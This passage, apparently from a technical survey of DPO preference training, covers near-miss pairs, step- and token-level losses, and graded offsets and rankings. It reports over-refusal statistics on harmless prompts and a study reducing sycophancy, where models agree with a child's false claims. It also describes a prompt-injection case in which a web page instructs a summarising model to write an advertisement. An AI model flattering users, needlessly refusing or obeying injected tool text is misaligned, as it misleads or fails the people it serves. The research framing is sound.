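These results give little evidence about near misses, because the researchers defined difficulty by ratings, and responses with closer ratings tended to be further apart according to a text-embedding model. The pair of 408 and 398 has the reverse pattern, with similar text but clearly different quality. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also uses ambiguous pairs, but as local hints about which direction is better rather than with a DPO-style loss.

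### Why near misses can help anyway

The advice on choosing pairs appears to conflict. Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly distinct responses and got their best refusal rates by discarding at least 85% of the data. Near-miss training deliberately pairs similar responses, and it has improved results in translation, mathematics and grid puzzles. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, so the explanations below are inferences, some better supported than others.

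The most important difference is probably whether the rejected response is wrong. Most of the refusal pairs contained two acceptable refusals, and the sentence about Dan is correct in both versions, so training on such pairs lowers the probability of a good response. A properly checked near miss contains a real error, so even if training also lowers the probability of the chosen response, it at least makes a mistake less likely. This cannot be a complete defence of near misses, because the gradient condition depends only on how the network represents 398, not on whether 398 is wrong.

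The effect on accuracy also depends on where the lost probability goes. If a correct solution to a maths problem loses probability to other correct solutions, accuracy can rise, as it did for Xiong and colleagues. The only correct direct answer to 17 × 24 is 408, apart from changes of format, so accuracy falls when 408 loses probability. In the refusal experiment, the alternative to refusing was to comply. Near-miss training is therefore riskiest for short answers with one correct form, although these are also the answers for which near misses are easiest to make.

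Response length also matters, because two long solutions can share most of their words and still have different hidden vectors after the error. Edit distance did not predict displacement. The near misses in the successful experiments may therefore have had moderate CHES scores. Computing the scores for those datasets would take only one forward pass over the data and would show whether the two sides' results concern the same kind of pair.

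Earlier likelihood training seems a weaker explanation. The translation and puzzle models had already learned their tasks that way, which may have ensured that displaced probability went to other good outputs. But the models in the No and Never experiment had likelihood training too, and Ren and Sutherland found that longer likelihood training made the probability of the chosen responses fall more afterwards.

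The added likelihood term is the remedy with the best direct evidence. In translation, DPO on near misses made the model slightly worse, and adding the term produced a significant improvement. But in the maths and puzzle experiments, training on near misses with DPO alone improved results, so the term is not always necessary. It can also harm a well-prepared model.

For short answers, a developer can tell which case applies by tracking the probability of the correct answer. For long answers, a fall in the chosen response's log-probability is only a warning, and the developer has to check whether fresh samples on unseen prompts are still correct. If fewer are correct as training continues, the developer can lower the learning rate, add the likelihood term, drop the pairs with the highest CHES scores, or train only on the tokens where the two responses differ.

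## Training on the step or token where the error occurs

A near miss is mostly correct, but the DPO loss scores the whole response. For example, a developer might pair a model's correct step-by-step solution to 17 × 24 with one that contains a carrying error.

| Step | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340 | 17 × 20 = 340 |
| 2 | 17 × 4 = 68 | 17 × 4 = 58 |
| 3 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 340 + 58 = 398 |

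The only mistake in the rejected solution is the 5 in step 2. Step 3 adds this wrong number correctly, but DPO also lowers the probability of step 3.

### Which tokens cancel

Because log-probabilities are sums over tokens, the margin can also be written token by token:

margin = β × [sum over chosen tokens of log(π/π_ref) − sum over rejected tokens of log(π/π_ref)]

Both solutions are identical up to "17 × 4 =". Each token up to that point follows the same text, so it has the same probability in both solutions, and its two terms and their gradients cancel. The first tokens that affect the loss are the 6 and the 5.

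The solutions share more text after that, such as the "340 +" in step 3, but it follows 68 in one and 58 in the other. The model assigns a separate probability in each context, so these terms do not cancel. Suppose the model writes 340 after the mistaken step with probability 0.99. At β = 0.1, lowering that to 0.01 would raise the margin by 0.1 × log 99 = 0.46, while halving the probability of the mistaken 5 would raise it by only 0.07. DPO can therefore reduce its loss more by making a correct step less likely than by making the error less likely. DPO also pushes up the probability of the same text in the chosen solution, which offsets some of this damage because the two contexts are so similar, but the terms are guaranteed to cancel only in the shared prefix.

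### Per-step DPO and the first pit

One remedy is to cut off the rejected solution at its error. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared this with ordinary DPO in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. Their models are old, but the comparison is still instructive. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on this data.

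Likelihood training on these solutions reduced errors slowly. The error rate fell roughly as D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the amount of data, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH. Imitating up to four of the model's own correct solutions per problem helped as much as doubling the data. Adding many more eventually stopped helping or did harm, because the researchers had checked only the final answers, so the model also learned to imitate meaningless steps. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives another $45. The model writes that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total, then ignores this and correctly answers 5.

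Standard DPO, which pairs a correct solution with a wrong one, did not improve on likelihood training, however much data the researchers used. Tuning β did not fully prevent a decline. Choosing the pairs whose wording differed most helped somewhat. Pang, Yuan and colleagues, however, improved GSM8K accuracy with whole-solution DPO.

The per-step version, which follows earlier work by Hwang and colleagues, is designed to find the "first pit", the step after which the model can no longer reach the right answer. For each problem, the researchers sampled eight wrong solutions. After every step in each solution, they had the model continue from there several times and checked the final answers. They scored each step by the chance that at least one of five continuations would reach the right answer. The table shows what these scores might be for the rejected solution above.

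| Solution so far ends with | One continuation succeeds | At least one of five succeeds | Change caused by the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.40 | 0.92 | – |
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.50 | 0.97 | +0.05 |
| 17 × 4 = 58 | 0 | 0 | −0.97 |
| 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pit is the first step with the lowest value, here 17 × 4 = 58. Using five continuations makes it easier to identify, because steps from which the model often recovers all have values close to 1. The rejected response ends at the pit, so the loss excludes the correct addition in step 3. The chosen response is a complete correct solution. If it also begins with 17 × 20 = 340, that step cancels out of the loss, but if it begins differently, DPO still lowers the probability of the correct first step in the rejected response.

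On both benchmarks, per-step DPO did about as well as likelihood training would have with eight times the data. According to the fitted curves, that means about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH. Imitating the model's own correct solutions accounts for a factor of two, so the wrong solutions contributed roughly another factor of four.

#### Unlearning steps that do not belong

Setlur and colleagues also tested whether the method could stop a model from producing misleading steps it had learned. They inserted such steps into correct solutions and trained a model to imitate the result, which made it worse than the starting model. Per-step DPO on that model's own failures then improved its accuracy by more than 6%. The method can find misleading steps because the model fails more often when it continues from them. In a fuller version, they also looked for low-value steps in correct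 solutions and rejected the text up to the first one. This further reduced the error rate on MATH at every data size.

#### The link to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the change in value that a step causes is its advantage, A. Setlur and colleagues prove that a form of per-step DPO has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which maximises the average, over solutions sampled from the starting model, of

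sum over steps of exp(A/β) × log π(step | question and earlier steps)

This is likelihood training on the model's own solutions, right and wrong, with a different weight for each step. At β = 0.1, the three steps in the example get weights of about 1.6, 0.00006 and 1, so the model would imitate the two correct calculations and almost ignore the mistake between them.

The theorem requires pairs that share a prefix and differ only in the next step, with better steps chosen more often. In most experiments, the researchers instead paired a complete solution with a truncated one, so the theorem explains why the method might work but does not guarantee the result.

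The method also needs a model that still makes errors on the steps it has not learned well. In a toy task of finding paths through a star-shaped graph, per-step DPO sharply reduced test errors when it started from a model with little likelihood training, or from one whose training had stopped at the best validation score. It gave no advantage over likelihood training when it started from an over-trained model, which had memorised the crucial choice in its training examples, so its continuations succeeded and the step no longer looked difficult.

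### Step-level training since 2024

Step-DPO (Lai and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct and an incorrect next step after the same correct prefix, so everything before the error cancels out of the loss. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses step-level preferences as a first stage in teaching models to correct themselves. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) samples new step-level pairs from the current model in each round, so that the pairs reflect its latest mistakes. The method trains a small add-on with pairs of high-level step descriptions, and the main model with pairs of the steps' detailed contents.

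The same idea suits agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes pairs for an agent that operates web pages. A checker passes or fails every action, and the developer looks for two attempts that reached the same page and then took different actions. If the task requires high priority, the chosen action might set a form's priority field to High and the rejected one to Low. Both actions share the same prompt, which includes a screenshot and the goal. This method needs no extra sampling, but a failed action is usable only if another attempt passed at the same page.

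Correcting steps does not help when the whole approach is wrong. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore trains a model to choose a strategy before it refines individual steps. In the multiplication example, a model that adds the numbers instead can correctly write 17 + 24 = 41. A step-level checker that looks only at the arithmetic would miss that the model chose the wrong operation.

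### Weighting individual tokens

Steps can still contain many correct tokens, so some researchers weight each token separately. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, worked on models that practise conversation with autistic children. A therapist should not agree when a child says that apples are blue, but language models often do. This failing is known as sycophancy. The researchers collected replies from models, then had GPT-4.1 correct the sycophantic ones with as few changes as possible and write bad versions of the good ones, which gave 912 training pairs.

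TD-DPO finds the text that the chosen and rejected replies share. In the rejected reply, it doubles the weight on the log-probabilities of tokens that differ and halves the weight on those of shared tokens. It leaves the weights in the chosen reply unchanged. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 182 test conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Repetition is the share of repeated four-token sequences.

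| Training | Weight on shared tokens (chosen / rejected) | Replies without sycophancy | Repetition | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training on therapy dialogues | – | 58.2% | 0.98% | 9.5 |
| – then DPO | 1 / 1 | 86.8% | 4.13% | 17.8 |
| – then DPO without shared tokens | 0 / 0 | 87.9% | 0.45% | 9.3 |
| – then TD-DPO | 1 / 0.5 | 92.3% | 0.33% | 7.8 |
| – then TD-DPO with both replies reweighted | 0.5 / 0.5 | 90.1% | 1.41% | 11.0 |
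| – then TD-DPO with only the chosen reply reweighted | 0.5 / 1 | 80.8% | 5.28% | 17.2 |

Further likelihood training on the chosen replies reached only 68.1%, so the rejected replies were useful here. TD-DPO led DPO by ten replies, and it also led on two other models.

To find out why DPO caused repetition, Lai and colleagues measured how much training had changed the probability of each token in reference replies. DPO and TD-DPO had changed the differing tokens by similar amounts, but DPO had changed the shared tokens more. DPO had also lowered the probability of the end-of-text token at the point where a reply should stop. When the model failed to stop there, it kept generating text and often repeated itself.

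This may be because the end-of-text token does not cancel under the cancellation rule. Both replies end with it, but it follows different text in each, so DPO directly lowers the probability of stopping after the rejected reply. The chosen replies in the training pairs were also about a quarter longer on average, which may have contributed.

The same rule may explain why it matters which reply gets the new weights. With TD-DPO's weights, the two replies' effects on a shared opening no longer cancel. The chosen reply pushes the opening's probability up with full weight and the rejected reply pushes it down with half weight, so the net effect is like a mild likelihood term. Reweighting only the chosen reply pushes the opening's probability down instead, and that version had the most repetition. This explanation is incomplete because the weights on the differing tokens also changed.

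#### Finding harmful penalties from gradients

Comparing texts shows where two responses differ, but not which of the differing tokens are wrong. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, use gradients instead. For each rejected token, they calculate the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the chosen response, and with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. They take the larger result, s, and set the token's weight to

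σ(−s / largest |s| in the response)

When s is large and positive, lowering the token's probability would also lower the probability of good responses, so the token gets a low weight. In the multiplication example, the correct "340 +" after 58 should get a lower weight than the mistaken 5.

Olmo 3 7B averaged 39.9 over 11 benchmarks before preference training. After training on about 209,000 pairs, it averaged 41.0 with DPO and 42.0 with GAW-PO. GAW-PO's gain was nearly twice DPO's, though it did worse than DPO on three of the benchmarks. The difference was much larger at small β, where DPO allows bigger changes to the model. At β = 0.002, the model lost almost all of its ability with DPO, while GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.8, which was higher than DPO's at any β tested. Both methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times the original DPO default, and a lower rate might have preserved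 more of the model's ability with DPO.

The formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so GAW-PO also weakens the downward push overall, much as DPO-Shift does. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so the weaker push does not explain all of the benefit. Dutulescu and colleagues calculate the weights once, before training, whereas *Se-DPO* (2026) updates its token weights as the model changes and reports a large advantage over keeping them fixed.

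#### Protecting the uncertain tokens

A third approach keeps the DPO loss unchanged and adds a likelihood term for low-probability tokens in the chosen response. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract information from scientific papers and patient messages as structured records. A correct and an incorrect record may share every bracket and field name and differ in one label. The researchers counted which labels their fine-tuned model confused on validation data, then made rejected records by swapping in those labels and adding other small errors. The likelihood term applies only to chosen tokens whose probability is below a threshold, so it skips brackets the model already gets right.

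In labelling relations between scientific concepts, DPO improved F1 over likelihood training by an average of 0.6 points across six models, and TAB-PO improved it by 7.9. Adding a penalty whenever the whole chosen response lost probability fell far short of TAB-PO's improvement. The result supports concentrating on the uncertain tokens, though the likelihood term may contribute more to the improvement than the rejected records do.

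### Translators' corrections as pairs

When somebody corrects a model's output, the correction also marks the error, so nobody has to label it separately. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) used corrections by professional translators at the software company SAP. The company's English–German dictionary lists 27 possible translations of "transfer", including *Übertragung* for data and *Übergabe* for goods. The researchers found 123,518 cases in which a machine had used one valid dictionary term and the translator had replaced it with another.

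They first trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model on the corrected sentences. The model then chose some dictionary term 94.4% of the time but the right one only 53.7% of the time, and in 34.4% of cases it repeated the original machine's mistake. They continued training with several combinations of likelihood losses and a preference loss, which was a variant of IPO without a reference model. They applied these losses either to the whole sentence or only to the tokens of the term. COMET is an automatic score of translation quality.

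| Further training | Correct terms | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 83.14 |
| Likelihood on terms | 56.1% | 82.74 |
| Likelihood on sentences and terms | 55.8% | 83.01 |
| Likelihood and preference on sentences | 54.6% | 82.65 |
| Likelihood and preference on terms | 55.9% | 82.62 |
| Likelihood on sentences, preference on terms | 55.6% | 83.15 |
| All four losses | 56.3% | 83.03 |

Applying the preference loss to individual terms instead of whole sentences raised accuracy by a point and avoided the drop in quality. Training on terms alone made the translations worse overall, so the model still needed likelihood training on full sentences.

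The rejected terms added little. Likelihood training on sentences and terms reached 55.8%, half a point below the best result, without using the machine's mistakes. Berger and colleagues found statistically significant gains only for the last two rows, but this does not show that those settings beat likelihood training. Translators do not all choose the same term, which may also limit what any method can learn.

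*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that when users edit a model's response, a developer can train the model to imitate the edited text or pair it with the original for DPO. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) builds pairs that differ only by small local edits and tests losses designed for very similar responses.

### Imitating only the correction

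If most of the benefit comes from knowing where the error is, a developer might not need the rejected response. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to obey instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese or avoid commas. An editor, made up of simple scripts and GPT-5, finds the first violation and replaces it. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. Likelihood training applies only to the corrections, which average fewer than two tokens each. A KL penalty on the rest of the text keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

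The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the instruction, and accuracy on olympiad problems without any such instruction.

| Training | Benchmark instructions | New prompts | New kinds of instruction | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating the whole edited responses | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
| Imitating whole GPT-5 responses | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |
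| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Imitating the corrections, fixed data | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
| Imitating the corrections, new data during training | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |

Imitating the whole edited responses gave a result of 40%, while imitating only the corrections in the same fixed data gave 87%. The KL penalty explains little of this gap, since imitating only the corrections still gave 85% without it, although the penalty was important for new kinds of instruction. In the whole responses, the handful of corrected tokens had less influence on training because they were mixed with thousands that the model would have written anyway.

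Most of these instructions concern format, where violations are easy to find. In a further experiment, the researchers taught the model to draft an answer, check it against the user's requirements and revise it. For prompts with one requirement, accuracy rose from 85% to 96% on the types of requirement seen in training. It did not improve on other types, mainly because the model failed to detect its own violations.

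#### The missing comparison with DPO

Yakovleva and colleagues write out a DPO loss for the same edits, with the correction as the chosen response and the model's original tokens as the rejected one, but they leave the experiment to future work. That experiment would separate locating an error from lowering its probability. DPO on near misses normally does both at once.

There is reason to expect similar results at first, because likelihood training pushes down the most probable alternatives the most, and the model's original token is likely to be one of them at the point of error. The model also wrote the text leading up to the error itself, unlike when it is trained to imitate a whole correct solution.

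The two losses behave differently once the original token has become rare, because likelihood training hardly pushes it down further, while DPO continues until the margin is large. DPO might therefore make the error rarer, which would matter most if even occasional failures were serious. But it could also lower the probability of the correct token through likelihood displacement, which likelihood training on that token would not normally do.

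A fair test would use the same edits and KL penalty for both losses, and track the probabilities of the correct token, the original token and the alternatives. Better results from DPO on new prompts would be good evidence that explicitly training against near misses helps. If DPO did no better, the rejected response would be useful mainly for finding the error, and developers could drop it from the loss once they had a correction.

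### What it costs to find the error

Sampling continuations takes a lot of computation. With eight wrong solutions per problem, five steps in each and five continuations per step, per-step DPO needs 200 continuations per problem, or two million for 10,000 problems. The eightfold gain is in training data and does not account for this computation. Using more computation to save data made sense when the problems came from a paid model and the continuations from a small one, but it is less attractive to a developer who already has plenty of problems.

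Using a strong model to find the error can be cheaper than sampling. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), which applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, includes a prompt for GPT-o1 to identify the number of the first wrong step, given the question, the correct answer and a failed solution. GAW-PO needs neither samples nor a judge, but calculating its weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. Developers can reuse the weights in later runs on the same data.

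Locating an error at the wrong step can do more harm than locating it vaguely, because all of the downward push on probability then falls on a correct step. Per-step DPO can make this mistake on problems that the model never solves. Every step in these problems has a value of zero, so the rule for finding the first pit selects the first step, even if it is correct. Developers can avoid this by dropping these problems.

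Locating the error takes little work when a person has already corrected the output or when the developer made the near miss by inserting a known mistake. Comparing the two texts is enough to find it, and the developer can then cut both responses off just after the error or give the differing tokens more weight. When the whole answer is as short as 408 or 398, there is almost nothing to narrow down.

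## Graded labels: offsets, weights and rankings

When 408 is the chosen answer to 17 × 24, the DPO loss applies the same formula to the rejected answers 398 and 41, although 398 is off by 10 and 41 is off by 367. A developer with grades for the answers can use them to change the loss. An offset requires a wider gap between some responses than between others, a weight makes some pairs count for more, and a ranking compares several responses at once. These methods differ most in how they treat the near miss, 398, and some penalise it less.

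### Offsets

Amini and colleagues subtract an offset Δ from the margin, in a method they call DPO with an offset (ODPO):

loss = −log σ(margin − Δ)

When Δ is zero, this is ordinary DPO. The weight on the pair is now σ(Δ − margin). When Δ is positive, this weight starts above one half and fades later than in ordinary DPO, so training pushes the two responses further apart.

The derivation assumes that a judge perceives each reward with random error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice in models of decisions, the chance that the better response seems better is σ(difference in reward), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that it seems better by more than Δ is σ(difference in reward − Δ). ODPO substitutes implicit rewards into this second formula and maximises the resulting probability.

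By default, the offset is the logarithm of the gap in score:

Δ = α × log(score of y_w − score of y_l), with α = 1

Suppose a rater gives the answer 408 five points, 398 four points and 41 one point. The scores for 408 and 398 differ by 1, so the offset is log 1 = 0 and the loss is the same as in standard DPO. The scores for 408 and 41 differ by 4, so the offset is log 4 = 1.39. At β = 0.1, the margin reaches that offset only when the ratio of 408's probability to 41's has grown by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

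Substituting the logarithm into the loss gives an equivalent form:

loss = log(1 + gap × exp(−margin))

The offset therefore also acts as a weight. At the start of training, the pair with 41 has a weight of 0.8, and the pair with 398 has the usual 0.5. When both margins are large, the push on the pair with 41 is nearly four times as strong. A gap below 1 makes the offset negative, so the pair counts for less than it would in DPO. The unit of the score matters because multiplying every score by 10 adds 2.3 to every offset.

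The sentiment experiment used the same film-review task as Rafailov and colleagues. The reward was at most 0.5 for a negative review and at least 1.5 for a positive one. The offset could therefore be positive only for a pair with one of each, and was −0.69 or lower for two reviews of the same kind. Some of ODPO's advantage may come from giving less weight to pairs of similar quality, rather than from further separating the reviews in the other pairs.

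Amini and colleagues trained models at many values of β and looked for those that no other model beat on both reward and divergence from the reference model. When they trained on 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, ODPO produced all of these models, and with 7,500 pairs it produced two thirds of them. In a second experiment, they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half, while DPO hardly reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods had similar results.

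The evidence from summarisation is weaker. The scores were human ratings of Reddit post summaries on a seven-point scale. With GPT-4 as the judge, ODPO's summaries beat DPO's in 48% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. Each temperature was tested on 100 prompts, so only the 62% result is clearly above half.

In the sentiment task, using the logarithm of the gap as the offset, rather than the raw gap, let models reach a reward of about 0.8 at a lower divergence (0.4 compared with around 1). Raising α from 0 to 1 tended to increase both the reward and the divergence.

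### Offsets for levels of authority

An offset does not have to come from a rating. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, set it by whose instructions a response disobeys. Their prompts contain instructions from five levels of authority:

- Level 0: the platform's rules
- Level 1: the developer's system prompt
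- Level 2: settings for the individual user
- Level 3: the user's message
- Level 4: documents and tool outputs

When instructions from two levels of authority conflict, the chosen response follows the higher level and the rejected response follows the lower. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to write an advertisement, the summary is the chosen response and the advertisement is the rejected one.

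Let i be the level that should prevail and j the level that conflicts with it. The researchers compared two rules, or schedules, for the offset:

linear: Δ = α × (j − i)

bilateral: Δ = α × (j − i) × (4 − i)

The linear schedule depends only on the distance between the levels, while the bilateral schedule also depends on how much authority the response ignores. The table compares two conflicts between neighbouring levels at the settings the researchers used, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The last two columns show how much the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must grow for the margin to reach the offset.

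| Conflict | Linear offset | Bilateral offset | Growth, linear | Growth, bilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform rules and system prompt (0 and 1) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 20 times | 163,000 times |
| User's message and tool output (3 and 4) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20 times | 20 times |

The largest bilateral offset is 4.8, for a tool output that overrides a platform rule, and meeting it would require the ratio to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10²⁰. The offset is a soft target, although Bolliger and Jäger describe it as a minimum that training enforces, and they acknowledge that a model may never reach the larger offsets. They estimate that DPO usually increases the log of the ratio by 1 to 5. After an increase of 5, a pair with the 4.8 offset would still have a weight of 0.99, compared with 0.38 in ordinary DPO.

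An offset this large almost removes the fading weight that keeps DPO stable. Short training probably prevented the collapse into meaningless text that Rafailov and colleagues saw without that weight. The researchers trained in three stages, beginning with the widest conflicts, and each stage made one pass over its data. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss became both the starting point and the reference model for the next stage.

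They first used likelihood training to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise markers for the five levels, then trained it on about 8,700 pairs. In about 2,000 of the pairs, the rejected response was an unnecessary refusal and the offset was zero. Adherence in the table below is the share of conflicts in which the model followed only the higher level, averaged over the ten combinations of levels. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

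| Training | Adherence, all | Adherence, neighbouring levels | Adherence, levels 0 and 4 | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 33.2% | 22.3% | 57.5% | 9.2% |
| – then DPO | 81.4% | 70.4% | 90.0% | 12.0% |
| – then DPO with linear offsets | 71.9% | 61.9% | 75.0% | 2.4% |
| – then DPO with bilateral offsets | 83.8% | 71.9% | 97.5% | 5.7% |

Bilateral offsets gave the highest adherence and halved DPO's rate of unnecessary refusals. The lead in adherence is only 2.4 points, with one training run per method and at most 1,000 test conflicts, so it could be due to chance. The reduction in refusals is more convincing. The bilateral model was slightly less robust on a public collection of prompt-injection attacks.

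The linear results do not fit easily with the idea that a larger offset simply produces a larger separation. For conflicts between levels 0 and 4, adherence was 90% with DPO (offset 0), 75% with the linear schedule (offset 1.2) and 97.5% with the bilateral schedule (offset 4.8). Repeated runs would show whether the drop under the linear schedule is real. The choice of α cannot explain it, because the researchers tuned α on that schedule.

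Every method did worst on conflicts between neighbouring levels, which are the most subtle. Among conflicts where the same level should prevail, both schedules give these the smallest offset. Bolliger and Jäger recognise that this gives the hardest cases the weakest training signal, which is partly why they introduced the conflicts in stages. An offset based on quality treats 408 and 398 in the same way.

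### Weights

A weight multiplies the loss of the whole pair:

loss = −w × log σ(margin)

Doubling w has the same effect as including the pair twice. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) used weights in *GFRIEND* to train a model that judges answers. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes out its reasoning and picks an answer. The researchers sampled several judgements for each labelled comparison and graded them by correctness and by confidence, measured as the probability the model assigned to its own text. A correct judgement has a grade of 2 if the model was confident and 1 if it was not, and a wrong judgement has a grade of −2 or −1 respectively.

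Each training pair combines a correct judgement with a wrong one, and its weight is

w = log(1 + exp(α × difference in grade))

With α = 1, differences of 2, 3 and 4 give weights of 2.13, 3.05 and 4.02. A confident correct judgement is never paired with a hesitant correct one, so the model does not learn that distinction directly.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 labelled comparisons. Its judgements were correct 83.9% of the time with the weights and 66.2% with ordinary DPO. The gain of nearly 18 points is surprisingly large, because at any α the heaviest pairs count for less than twice as much as the lightest. Assigning the same weights to the pairs at random would show how much of the gain comes from the grades.

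In the multiplication example, this rule would give more weight to the pair with the near miss. The toy model assigns about equal probability to 408 and 398, and much less to 41. With a suitable confidence threshold, the grades would be 2 for 408, −2 for 398 and −1 for 41. The pair with 398 would have a weight of 4.02 and the pair with 41 a weight of 3.05. If the grades measured closeness to the right answer instead, 398 would get −1 and 41 would get −2, and the two weights would swap.

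### Severe errors and frequent errors

An offset or weight that grows with the quality gap puts the least pressure on the model to separate the preferred response from a near miss, even if the near miss is the error that the developer most wants to remove. Methods based on hard negatives instead select near-miss pairs or give them more weight. The right choice depends on how much harm each error does and how often the model makes it.

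Suppose the answer goes on an invoice and the harm from a mistake is proportional to its size. The toy model writes 398 with probability 0.35, so this near miss does an average harm of 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 per question. It writes 41 with probability 0.05, for an average of 0.05 × 367, or about 18. The absurd answer does more harm on average, so training should push harder against it. If the answer is instead one step in a calculation that any mistake would ruin, both errors are equally harmful when they occur. The near miss then does seven times as much harm on average because it is seven times as common.

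How pairs should be weighted also depends on where they come from. If a developer samples rejected answers from the model, 398 will appear about seven times as often as 41. The data then already reflects how often the model makes each error, so weighting pairs by severity makes the total training pressure roughly proportional to the expected harm. If the developer instead constructs one pair for each type of error, the data doesn't reflect frequency, and weighting by severity alone will give too little weight to the near miss.

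Some serious errors, such as letting a tool output override a platform rule, are too rare to appear in samples. It is reasonable to construct pairs for these errors and add a large offset, because even occasional failures matter. However, a large offset keeps training against a response that may already be very improbable, which is the condition for the squeezing effect. A large offset achieves little for a rare, harmless mistake, such as misreading an operation in a quiz.

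When the near miss is the main problem, a developer can give every pair the same offset, or base the offset or weight on the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. Likelihood displacement is still a risk, so the developer has to track the probability of 408 itself.

### Rankings

A ranking uses all the grades in one comparison. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge first picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Write R for the implicit reward. The probability of ranking 408 first, 398 second and 41 third is

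exp(R(408)) / [exp(R(408)) + exp(R(398)) + exp(R(41))] × exp(R(398)) / [exp(R(398)) + exp(R(41))]

The loss is minus the logarithm of this product. All the implicit rewards start at zero, so the probability is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and the loss is 1.79.

The near miss, 398, is the chosen response in the second factor. At the start of training, the first factor pushes its logit down with a strength of 1/3 and the second pushes it up with a strength of 1/2, so the full ranking raises it. The table shows one step in the imaginary model with a separate logit for every answer, using a step size that changes the logits by exactly these amounts. The middle row uses only the first factor, which puts 408 above both wrong answers but doesn't rank the wrong answers against each other.

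| Training | 408 | 398 | 41 | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 408 above both wrong answers | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 408 above 398 above 41 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The near miss, 398, still becomes less probable in the last row, but only because 408 gains so much. Once 408 is far ahead, the first factor has almost no effect, while the second keeps raising 398 until it is far above 41. If the ranking contains no correct answer, nothing offsets this increase, and 408 can lose probability to 398, as in the earlier example of training on 398 and 41 alone.

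#### Several responses at one level

Plackett–Luce needs a complete order, but grades usually put several responses on the same level. For example, 408 and "four hundred and eight" might be correct, 398 and 428 near misses, and 41 wrong. The exact probability of such a grouping is a sum over every possible order within each level, and a level with ten responses has 3.6 million orders. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, replace the sum with a simpler loss. For each response y above the lowest level, they add

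−log[exp(R(y)) / sum of exp(R) over all responses at the same level and below]

With one response per level, this is the Plackett–Luce loss. With several responses per level, Zhu and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound on the exact loss, up to a constant. Responses at the same level compete for the same total, and the loss is lowest when their implicit rewards are equal. The simplified loss therefore pulls the implicit rewards of 398 and 428 together, whereas the exact loss is designed to leave their order open.

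Zhu and colleagues built the method for recommendation, where a language model suggests items such as films. Using film ratings from MovieLens, they compared four levels of preference with two. With four levels, the score for the top five suggestions rose from 0.0650 to 0.0732, or about 13%, for a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, and a 3-billion-parameter model also improved. The two-level score is the same as in their main experiment, where the negatives were films the user had not rated, so some of the gain may come from including more rated films rather than from ordering them.

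#### When the near miss deserves to win

Raising the probability of a film that a user rates four out of five does no harm, because the film is still a good suggestion, but 398 is a wrong answer however close it is to 408. Partial credit for 398 makes the best model under the reward write it more often and 408 less often. Suppose β is 1, 408 has a reward of 2 and every wrong answer has a reward of 0. By the formula for the best model, 408 then has a probability of 0.83 and 398 has a probability of 0.10. If 398 gets a reward of 1 for being close, the probabilities become 0.71 and 0.23.

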